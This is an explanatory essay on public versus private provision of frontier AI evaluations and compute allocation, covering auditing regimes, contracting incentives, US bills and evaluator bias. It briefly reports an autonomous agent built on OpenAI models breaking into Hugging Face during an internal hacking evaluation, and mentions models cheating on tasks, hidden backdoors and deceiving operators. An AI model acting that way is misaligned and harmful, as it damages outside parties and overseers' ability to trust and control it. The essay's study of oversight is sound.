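# Public and private provision of AI evaluation and frontier compute allocation

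## What evaluating AI and allocating compute involve, and who does each now

A few companies build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Somebody has to test these models for dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Somebody also has to decide which developers get the scarce computing power needed to train and run the models, and check how they use it. A government has to choose whether to do each job with its own staff, hire or appoint others to do it, supervise private firms, or stay out. *Provision* means doing the work, as distinct from paying for it or regulating it.

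Those who want public provision of testing argue that a company has too much to gain from a good result to choose its own examiner. Critics reply that public bodies have interests too. Many draw on public choice, the branch of economics that explains government decisions by the incentives of officials, politicians and lobbies. A further argument concerns capacity, since demand for tests and computing power changes quickly and any provider has to forecast it and recover when the forecast is wrong.

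The labels "public" and "private" don't separate who pays, who sets the rules, who does the work and who judges the result, and the answers often differ within a single industry. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. In American civil aviation, government officials take a large part in every stage of certifying an aircraft. For radio devices, private firms gather and judge the evidence, and the government judges only the firms. One party can also fund work that another does. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways to get a test of an AI model written: a government agency leads, an agency works with a contractor, a third party does it on a grant, or the AI company does it. When a ministry provides the grant, taxpayers fund a test written outside the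 government.

### Evaluations, audits and access

An *evaluation* is a test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can get it to do. Examples include giving a model exam questions in virology and watching whether it cheats on a programming task. An *audit* is an outside check of whether a company's claims, controls or use of resources meet a stated standard. An auditor might check whether the company guards its model files as well as it promised, which testing the model would not show.

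Usage in the field is looser than this. Stein and colleagues use "audit" for everything, including exploratory tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a combination of evaluation and *verification*, which means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as the amount of computing power a company reports having used in training. It counts a model as "frontier" if it trails the best by no more than a year. One person who wants "AI audits" may therefore mean a multiple-choice exam, while another means an inspection of the server room, and an argument for putting civil servants in charge of one may not apply to the other.

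What an evaluation can find depends on how much access the evaluator has to the model. With *black-box* access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a customer does. With *white-box* access, the evaluator can also read the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it produces an answer, trace how small changes would alter that answer, and retrain the model towards a goal the evaluator chooses. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places a *grey-box* level between the two, where the evaluator can see some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or retrain the model on outside data within limits.

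The difference matters a lot when a model fails to answer a dangerous question. The model may lack the knowledge, or its makers may have trained it to withhold what it knows. Somebody who can only query the finished product will struggle to tell which. A company can help by supplying a version without the refusal training, which it can do without giving access to the model's internals. Retraining the model on relevant material tests it more thoroughly, since this can draw out abilities that ordinary questions miss. Charnock and colleagues add that no sample of questions covers everything a user might type, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

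Deeper access is riskier, though, because an evaluator who can see a model's internals could reconstruct parts of it, and a leak would give a rival or a hostile state something valuable. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can contain most of this risk by letting evaluators in through a controlled interface or on company premises, so that the model's files never leave the company's servers. Access also includes how long evaluators have with the model. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the American developer Anthropic released in 2025, had about a week.

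### The steps of an evaluation and the people who take them

Stein and colleagues divide the work into developing the test, collecting evidence with it, and judging the evidence. For a test made of exam questions, development means matching the questions to the risk, which requires people who know the subject and people who know AI. Collecting evidence is largely the engineering work of formatting the questions, connecting them to the model and running them. Judging means deciding what the scores imply and whether more tests are needed, then writing the report.

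Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, divides AI evaluation into generating facts and analysing evidence. Shlegeris thinks these need such different skills that the same organisation may have no reason to do both, and complains that much writing on the subject, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, lumps them together. By this division, the nonprofit METR generates facts when it tests a model for dangerous abilities, and analyses evidence when it reviews a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models. Keeping the two close has some advantage, since the person who judges a puzzling score often needs to order another test. But the distinction does show why there may be no single answer to the question of who should evaluate AI.

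Stein and colleagues also sort evaluators into four kinds by their relation to the company being tested, and use the literature on auditing in other industries to describe the typical traits of each.

| Kind of evaluator | Who does the work | Independence | Staff and money | Expertise | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | A government body's own staff | Under public scrutiny | Hard to change quickly | Grows if the public cares about the subject | Security clearances and legal mandates |
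| Publicly appointed | A private body that a public authority chooses | Good work helps it win the next appointment | Slow tendering | Specialists | Depends on clearance |
| Company-selected | A private body that the tested company chooses | Leniency helps it win the next contract | A flexible market | Specialists | Depends on clearance |
| Internal | The company's own staff | Shares the company's interests | On hand | Knows the product | Full |

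These types are idealised and not based on measurements of AI evaluators. Stein and colleagues themselves warn that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest in practice, for instance because they also sell consulting.

Several organizations can share the work of a single evaluation. Suppose a company has trained but not yet released a model, and wants to know whether it would help a biology graduate without laboratory experience grow a dangerous virus. A national institute develops the test, because its biologists hold security clearances and know which steps amateurs usually fail at. They write 150 laboratory problems and, before anyone has seen a result, set the danger threshold at the score that trained virologists reach. A private testing firm, which the company picked and pays, gives the problems to a version of the model without refusal training. The firm has only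 black-box access, so the company's own engineers do the work that requires access to the model's internals. They retrain the model on virology papers and record how far the score rises. A panel of scientists, appointed by a regulator and paid from a levy on AI developers, reads both sets of results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

All four kinds of evaluator took part in this test, so neither "public" nor "private" describes it well. Small changes in who does what would change the test's value. If the company writes the problems, the panel judges the company on problems the company chose. If the regulator cannot appoint the panel and the company's engineers judge their own results, the institute's careful problems offer little protection. If the institute also collects the evidence, it needs engineers and machines as well as biologists, and it needs them in the weeks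 when the model is ready.

### Building, allocating and auditing compute

*Frontier compute* means the large clusters of specialised chips that developers use to train and run frontier models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers some 500 such systems, each of which had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it started operating. The leading system in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 AI chips, its hardware cost about $7 billion, and it needed some 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 American households. Between 2019 and 2025, the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months and their hardware cost doubled every year.

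Building this capacity means buying chips, securing electricity and constructing data centres before anyone knows exactly how much they will be used. *Compute allocation* is deciding who may use how much of it, whether by price, plan, queue or legal limit. A *compute audit* checks who holds or uses large amounts of compute and for what purpose. Verifying a company's figure for the compute used in a training run would be a small audit. Different organisations can build, allocate and audit compute. For example, a state may own a supercomputer but let a committee of scientists allocate its hours, and an inspector can check a cluster that the government neither built nor allocates.

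Allocation also happens at more than one level. *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, describes how a large technology company splits its chips between outside customers who rent them, its own AI laboratory, and products such as the systems that choose advertisements. A developer then divides the compute it has obtained among its own uses. In 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half of its compute for research and training and about half for answering users' requests, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Compute for safety tests has to come from the same supply. A public authority that wanted to influence allocation would have to choose a level, because giving a university access to a cluster requires very different powers from limiting what a developer does with chips it already rents.

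### Who does what at the end of 2026

Governments test frontier models by agreement with the companies. In the United States, this is done by the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), whose name uses the Trump administration's term for AI in general. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI). By May 2026 the American centre, then still called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers frequently gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that all five major American developers take part. AISI also receives models before release under voluntary agreements, and The Indian Express'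 *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that in October it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Nonprofits such as METR work inside some of the companies, and the companies' own staff also test the models.

Companies have a much larger role in compute than in evaluation, and that role grew quickly. In the data of Pilz and colleagues, the private share of total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. They class a system as private if a company owns it and as public if a government body or a university does. The small remainder consists of systems with both kinds of owner and private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

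Their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the shift towards private ownership looks real. Governments publicise their machines more readily than companies do, which suggests that the true private share is, if anything, higher. Epoch AI estimates that public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year and companies' capacity by a factor of 2.7. El Capitan, the American government's machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was the largest public system that Pilz and colleagues knew of, and it had 22% of the performance of Colossus.

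According to a newer Epoch AI count, which tracks chips instead of clusters, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The count does not divide owners into public and private, but all five are companies, so the private share was at least 71%.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, so contracts between private firms determine much of how frontier compute is allocated. Governments and universities can rent from the same companies, so public use can exceed the public sector's 15% share of ownership. States also run programmes that give researchers access to shared machines, such as the US National AI Research Resource and the EU's EuroHPC. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) presents both as models for wider public access.

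Checking who uses what is the least developed of the three compute jobs. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its total capacity over time, which it gave in terms of electrical power. Epoch AI estimates the others' capacity from financial filings, analysts' reports and what the developers reveal about power, and expresses it in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip. It puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Its plausible range for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is 1.0 to 2.5 million, so either could have had more.

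## The case for public evaluators

The argument for having government staff test frontier models starts with the fact that when testing fails, the people hurt may have no connection to the company or its customers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), this happened during an internal evaluation of an unreleased model's hacking ability. Hugging Face had no part in the test and no say in the precautions. When a company decides how much to spend on testing, it counts the losses it expects to bear itself, such as lawsuits and lost customers, but has little reason to count losses to others, which economists call externalities.

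Externalities alone don't justify a government laboratory, because a law that made developers pay for the damage they cause might work just as well. The rest of the argument is that a good test of these risks is hard to buy.

Testers handle information that could do harm if it leaked. A tester who gets a model to explain a chemical weapon has found a method for getting the same answer again, and judging whether the answer is right may take classified knowledge. The results are also hard to check. A report that a model cannot plan a cyberattack looks much the same whether the tester spent a month or an afternoon trying to draw the ability out, and a sceptical reader would have to repeat most of the work to find out. Finally, nobody understands the risks well enough to have written a settled standard. A rule can state how strong a signal a radio may emit, and anyone with the right instrument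 will get the same reading, but no comparable rule or measurement exists for whether a model would deceive its operators.

The reader of an evaluation has to trust the evaluator, and the evaluator's motives matter more than its price. Research on auditors in other fields, including field experiments, suggests that depending on the company they inspect distorts what auditors report. Public bodies sell nothing to the company and answer to the public, which could make them the most independent evaluators.

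This last step is weaker than the others. The premises show that the tested company shouldn't control the evaluator, but a government can prevent that by choosing a private evaluator itself. Many who want independent testing ask only for independence. In a letter to the Senate in September, published by ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked for safety standards set by government and for audits that are "both mandatory and conducted independently". The letter doesn't specify who should conduct them. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that other high-stakes industries don't leave companies to evaluate their own risks, and gives drugs as the example. But drug companies run their own clinical trials under a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the example is a better argument for government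 setting the rules and judging the evidence than for government collecting it.

Two better reasons support using the government's own staff. First, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a plan to build a new industry of private assessors, points out that with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. Second, whoever does the tests learns from them, and Stein and colleagues note that private bodies don't always share their inside knowledge. They cite the oil companies' research on climate change and the auditors who withheld information about Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

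A public evaluator must also be independent of the government of the day. Public scrutiny is supposed to keep it honest, which requires it to publish its findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that in June the administration stopped the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, from publishing its assessments of models. A company-selected evaluator, though, answers to the company, and the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by evaluators they selected.

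### Who inspects in nine other industries

The main comparative evidence comes from Stein and colleagues, who studied eight American regimes and the EU's audits of large online platforms. The American regimes cover aircraft certification, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings of securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, in the power grid and among defence contractors. For each of the nine cases, they asked what makes inspection difficult or important and who does it. They scored seven factors as low, medium or high, using a rough measure for each factor.

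| Factor | Measure |
|---|---|
| Potential for harm to outsiders | Impact and likelihood of a related disaster in Britain's National Risk Register |
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of international standards, and the share still in development |
| Cost of verification | How invasive the inspection procedure is |
| Sensitivity of information | The strictest classification that applies to the documents |
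| Rarity of the skills | A typical specialist's salary |
| Importance to the public | Google News results for the industry's risks over five years |
| Market concentration | The Herfindahl index, which rises as fewer firms share the market |

The first four factors make up what Stein and colleagues call *criticality*. They score each factor 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high, then average all the factors. Cybersecurity at nuclear plants has the highest average at 2.66, followed by aircraft at 2.43 and medical software at 2.29. Online platforms average 2, and the power grid and defence contractors average 1.86 each. Credit ratings average 1.5, and radio devices and company accounts are lowest at 1.43.

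Public bodies do more of the work in the industries near the top. An attack on a nuclear plant could be catastrophic, the relevant documents are restricted, and the market has few operators. The public regulator and the operators' own staff both collect evidence, but only the regulator judges the result. The stakes are much lower for radio devices, and manufacturers release so many products that an agency could hardly test each one. Annual reports are also numerous, and private accounting firms do most of the checking.

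Separate figures from the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, which Stein and colleagues reproduce, are consistent with this. Van Loo compared how many inspectors and lawyers American regulators employ. Inspectors make up more than 85% of the combined total at the agencies for nuclear power, aviation, and food and drugs. They make up 53% at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees company accounts, and 34% at the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees radio devices.

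Stein and colleagues use the nine cases to derive a procedure for deciding who should do a given test. The first step is to assess criticality. If the potential harm is large, the risk uncertain, the information sensitive or verification costly, the evaluator should be a public body or a private one that a public authority appoints. An evaluator chosen by the company is acceptable only where people understand the risks well and the test follows a standard method. The second step is to consider who already has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them most cheaply. A large number of similar tests favours private firms, as long as the work doesn't expose sensitive information. The final step is to match the needs of the test to the kind of evaluator that typically meets them.

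For AI, the procedure favours public evaluators for some tasks and private ones for others. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security, when those tests need access to a model's internals or involve sensitive information. A team might combine officials, publicly appointed experts and senior company staff. Private auditors under public supervision could handle audits of a company's management and most audits of its security, because other industries have mature methods for both. Private evaluators could also run standardised black-box tests, where competition might produce better methods. Public bodies would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States.

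This division need not be permanent. According to Stein and colleagues, public bodies in aviation, medicine and several areas of cybersecurity used their access to learn what to look for and write standard guidelines, and over time private auditors took over some of the work. On this view, a government should do the tests that nobody yet knows how to do well, and hand them over to private auditors once they become routine.

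### How far the comparison supports the recommendation

Stein and colleagues assume, following the economist Claude Ménard, that a regime is effective when the inspector's characteristics suit the conditions of the industry. They did not measure whether any of the nine regimes works. Governments may inspect nuclear plants themselves and leave radios to private laboratories, but a practice that has lasted for decades can still be wrong. Stein and colleagues say that they describe existing practice and don't establish cause. They also plot the industries by rank, so the chart can't show whether aviation is slightly or vastly more critical than medical software.

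It is also hard to tell which way the cause runs, because two of the four measures of criticality depend on what the regulator has already decided. Inspections are invasive because somebody required them to be, and documents are restricted because a government restricted them. A government that wants close control of an industry will probably do both, and will also use its own inspectors, so the measures would rise together even if the underlying danger had no influence. Stein and colleagues gave AI a low provisional score for sensitive information because few rules limited sharing in 2024, and added that this would probably change. The score would then rise even if a leak could do no more harm than before.

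Some of the individual scores look doubtful too. The text describes the information in radio-device audits as less sensitive, yet the appendix scores it high, citing the same export controls as for aircraft. The scores for harm to outsiders rely on proxies: an accident with dangerous goods for medical software, and public disorder for online platforms. The table gives both proxies the same impact and probability, but medical software scores high and online platforms score low. The scores also draw on American production figures, which may explain the gap. If medical software scored low as well, it would tie with radio devices on criticality. The tie would be awkward because the FDA assesses medical products itself, and one such change matters when there are only nine cases.

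The comparison is also less decisive about AI than the recommendation implies. Stein and colleagues put AI's average score between 1.7 and 2.86, so it could be lower than the power grid's or higher than that of nuclear plants. They advise copying parts of the nuclear and aviation regimes only if policymakers accept that the risks are severe. Someone who expects AI to cause only modest harm could use the same procedure to defend a private market for nearly everything.

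I would not throw the study away for these reasons.

It divides the vague choice between public and private provision into jobs that a government can assign separately, and identifies what one would have to believe about AI to assign each of them. Whether public staff would do the critical jobs better depends on incentives, which economists have a theory about.

### When to keep a service in-house

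A government that wants independent tests could pay a private evaluator and write a careful contract. In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny analysed the choice between contracting out a service and providing it publicly, with prisons as their main example. In their model, whoever runs a service can look for ways to improve it and for ways to cut its cost, though the cost cuts also lower quality. Nobody can specify these ideas in a contract beforehand. A private contractor and a government employee differ in what they may do with such an idea and how much they gain from it.

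A contractor controls the premises and equipment, so it can make any cut that the contract doesn't forbid, and it keeps the whole saving. To profit from an improvement, it has to negotiate a higher price, which in the model gives it half of the improvement's value. An employee needs the government's permission for both cuts and improvements, and the government will refuse a cut that does more harm than it saves. The employee also gets a smaller share of an improvement's value, because the government can replace the employee and still use much of the idea. A contractor therefore has stronger incentives both to innovate and to cut costs in ways that no contract can rule out.

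Suppose an agency wants to know whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and its contract with a tester specifies 200 tasks but not how many attempts the model gets at each. Allowing one attempt instead of twenty saves the tester 10 (in any unit of money), but the test then misses abilities that appear only occasionally, which causes unseen harm of 15. The tester could also develop a better way of drawing out hidden abilities, which would be worth 20 and cost the tester 6.

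The contractor makes the cut, at a net loss to society of 5. It also develops the new method, because its half of the 20 in value is more than the cost of 6, and society gains a net 14. The agency turns down the cut, but an employee who keeps a quarter of the value doesn't develop the method, because the effort would cost 6 and bring in only 5.

| | Contractor, harm of 15 | Contractor, harm of 30 | Employee |
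|---|---|---|---|
| Cost cut | 10 − 15 = −5 | 10 − 30 = −20 | 0 |
| New method | 20 − 6 = 14 | 20 − 6 = 14 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | −6 | 0 |

Contracting is better by 9 if the harm is 15 and worse by 6 if it is 30. The two arrangements are equally good if the harm is 24.

In this model, the premises about AI don't all favour the same arrangement. Large externalities make a missed danger more harmful, and expensive verification makes a careless test harder to notice. Both are reasons to use employees rather than contractors. Poor understanding of the risks is another, because it makes a good contract harder to write, but it also makes new methods more valuable, and contractors have the stronger incentive to develop those. Testing AI for dangerous abilities has something in common with policing and the armed forces, where Hart, Shleifer and Vishny found a very strong case for in-house provision,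 and with weapons production, where innovation matters a great deal and they found a strong case for contracting.

A government can also increase the share of a new method's value that its employee keeps. If that share were more than 30% in the example, the employee would find the method worth developing, and in-house provision would beat contracting by 14 to 9 even with the smaller harm. An agency might do this by letting its scientists publish under their own names or promoting those who invent good tests.

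The advantage of employees depends on a supervisor who can recognise a harmful cost cut when someone proposes it. If nobody at the agency knows that one attempt per task is too few, a manager short of money will approve that cut as readily as a contractor would make it. The basic model also assumes that the government wants what is best for the public, which public choice economists dispute. Finally, the model compares employees with contractors hired by the government. It offers little support for using contractors hired by the company under test, which may want a careless evaluation.

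### Evaluators inside the companies

Most evaluations examine a finished or nearly finished model. The breach at Hugging Face involved an unreleased model, so an evaluator who arrived shortly before release would have come too late. This is one reason for proposals to station evaluators permanently inside AI companies.

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues for stationing evaluators inside AI companies. Leicht thinks many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to set up a training run, long before there is a product to test. Resident evaluators would read the company's internal messages and logs, request conversations with executives, and have a direct line to officials who can intervene. They could also investigate incidents properly. Leicht complains that outsiders whom developers invited to investigate a recent incident got six days.

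But Leicht wants private rather than public evaluators to do this, and argues that government lacks the experts. Several departments are fighting over who controls AI policy, and expertise built up in one may go to waste if another wins, whereas a private body can work for whichever department wins. Private evaluators also know the companies' staff and are more likely to hear what is going on. Finally, Leicht thinks it is too intrusive to have government officials involved in a company's daily business, and compares this to the Chinese Communist Party's presence in Chinese firms.

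The shortage of experts is a serious objection to using public staff immediately, though a government can hire, and Leicht accepts that it will need some expertise of its own to oversee private evaluators. Evaluators who get on well with a company's staff may learn more but also report less. Leicht acknowledges this danger and would reduce it by rotating evaluators. The worry about intrusion seems to me the hardest to answer, because it grows as evaluators get better access. Using private evaluators eases this worry only if the law limits what they must pass on, since evaluators who must give officials anything they ask for are in effect government observers inside the company.

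### Three bills in Congress

An earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would have created a government testing programme, partly to give Congress evidence for future laws, which companies have little reason to pay for. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the Department of Energy would run the programme, which would try to find models' vulnerabilities and use third-party evaluators, and developers could not market a system until it met the criteria.

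By December 2026 there were three main proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Only the SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing itself.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
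| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators |
| Access | Records, staff and systems, in the June draft behind the bill | Schiff has called for monitors inside companies | Evaluators inside companies, with tests before internal or external use |
| Power to block | Suspension for "imminent catastrophic risk", in the July version | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block release and issue emergency orders |

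The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. It grew out of a draft that Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published in June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would have had to hire a licensed auditor every six months, and give it full access, to check whether they were following safety plans they had written themselves. In the July version, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a Commerce Department official licenses the assessors, and the Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a company's AI development in an emergency. Trahan's November revision lets states keep stronger laws, which the July version would have restricted, but it still contains no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not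 signed on to it.

Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, but makes government approval a condition of release. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had called in September for a law requiring "truly independent monitors" within all AI companies. If approval is required, slow evaluation keeps a model off the market, so the company will press for quick answers. Under a power to suspend, delay favours the company, because the model goes ahead unless somebody finds a reason to stop it.

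The SAFE AI Act comes closest to adopting the full case for public evaluators. Government staff would work inside the companies and test models against standards that the government sets. The Commerce Department's testing centre could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), presents the bill as a minimum that states may exceed, with civil penalties for violations.

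Under the division of labour that Stein and colleagues recommend, public staff have the strongest claim to sensitive tests, but the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts give these tests to private bodies. The SAFE AI Act assigns them to government, which would need many capable evaluators quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise argues that requiring tests before release is effective only to the extent that the agency can keep up with new models.

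None of the three bills is law. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. If it passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would start almost at once. For more than a year, the government could therefore halt a model without having its own evaluators to judge whether it should.

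## Private evaluators chosen and paid by the companies they test

Until Congress passes one of these bills, outside testing of frontier models in the United States depends largely on whom the developers invite. Many of the invited testers work for private organisations. Only some of these organisations charge for their work, but all of them need the developer to give them access, and most hope to be invited back, which a harsh report could jeopardise.

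### How dependence biases a report

Suppose a testing firm expects to earn 40 (in any unit of money) from a client's future business, and a bad report would make the client 60% likely to leave. Honesty then costs the firm 24 on average. If the firm hides the bad result, there is a 5% chance that somebody finds out. The scandal would cost it 150, so hiding costs 7.5 on average. A firm that cares only about money will hide the result. In general, such a firm tells the truth only if

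chance of exposure × cost of exposure > chance of losing the client × value of the client.

Competition among evaluators can make this worse, because a client can threaten to leave only if it can hire another evaluator. If the client had to be tested and only one firm offered the test, that firm's chance of losing the client might be 10%. Honesty would then cost the firm 4, and it would report truthfully, although a monopolist has other temptations, such as charging a large sum for a good report. A firm with many rivals needs another reason to be honest, such as having its work rechecked. If rechecks raised the chance of exposure to 20%, hiding would cost 30, and honesty would again be more profitable.

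When companies choose their own evaluators, the results can be biased even if every evaluator is honest. For example, three firms might test the same model for hacking ability. The first gives it poor tools and finds that it completes 15% of the tasks, while the others work harder and get 30% and 38%. All three report their results accurately. A developer that wants a low score will hire the first firm next time, and if other developers do the same, the firm with the weakest methods will get the most work. Competition would reward rigour instead if readers could tell which firm had tested properly, but with AI they seldom can.

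### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether auditors behave this way comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an audit every year. Most of these plants hire and pay a private firm, which visits in three seasons, measures pollutants and sends its report to the plant and the regulator. The High Court, which set up the system, tried to limit conflicts of interest. A firm may audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers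 that the system produced unreliable information. An audit could cost as little as $200–300, and the price was often too low to cover the measurements, which suggests that auditors were not taking all of them.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use these private auditors. The researchers randomly placed half of the plants under a new system with four changes. Each plant had to use an auditor assigned at random. Auditors received a flat rate from a central pool, which covered the measurements and left a modest profit. Independent technical agencies made unannounced return visits, called back-checks, to measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a back-check was 20%. From the start of the second year, they also earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

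The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the same agencies measured pollution at a random sample of these plants too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the agencies' measurements under both systems.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, probably because the regulator was less likely to question them than readings far below it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so these plants had the most to fear from an accurate report.

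Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The result is also evidence against the view, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to the psychologist Max Bazerman and co-authors, that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to be impartial. A change in incentives was enough to alter what these auditors wrote, whatever ties they had to the plants.

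The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that pay for accuracy had a separate effect in the second year, but this evidence doesn't come from the random assignment. The 80% reduction therefore doesn't show what paying AI evaluators from a central fund would achieve on its own. The auditors remained private throughout. The state ordered the plants to accept them and backed the scheme with its power to punish, but civil servants didn't have to take over the measurements.

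### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Regulators in many countries rely on these grades, for instance to decide how much capital a bank must hold against a bond. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that turned home loans into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. A bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could try another.

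Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to establish the causes of the crisis. Its 2011 report found that Moody's, one of the three big rating agencies, had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of the mortgage securities that received this rating in 2006, 83% were later downgraded. The commission called the three agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". In its account of Moody's, it blamed pressure from the firms that paid for ratings and the drive for market share, but also flawed computer models, a lack of resources and weak public oversight.

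This mixture of causes makes the case harder to interpret, since an honest agency with a bad model of the housing market would also have issued bad ratings. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite help separate the explanations. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within one agency that judged the same kind of complex debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that handled the business of issuing them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Ignorance shared by the whole agency can't explain that gap. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

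Stein and colleagues scored credit ratings as far less critical than aircraft or nuclear plants. But the 2008 financial crisis shows how much damage evaluators chosen by the companies they assess can do, even in an industry that looks fairly safe by such measures, when regulators and investors rely on their reports.

### What carries over to AI

Some AI evaluators have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, which is being paid by the companies they test. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. It does accept model access and tokens (in effect, free use of the models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer can still decline to invite METR back.

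The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how this might affect a report. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. OpenAI also redacted nonpublic information. The researchers stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

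This worry is about future investigations, not METR's income, and a conscientious researcher could well share it. It still influences a report in the same direction as a fee would. Rumman Chowdhury, US science envoy for AI under President Biden, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

AI evaluators also have fewer potential clients than Gujarat's auditors did. An auditor who lost one plant could look for work at hundreds of others, but there are only about five American frontier developers. An evaluator that lost one as a client could lose access to a fifth of the models it most wants to study. But a nonprofit evaluator has a reason to be strict, because its donors support it for being credible and might leave if a later incident showed that it had gone easy on a developer.

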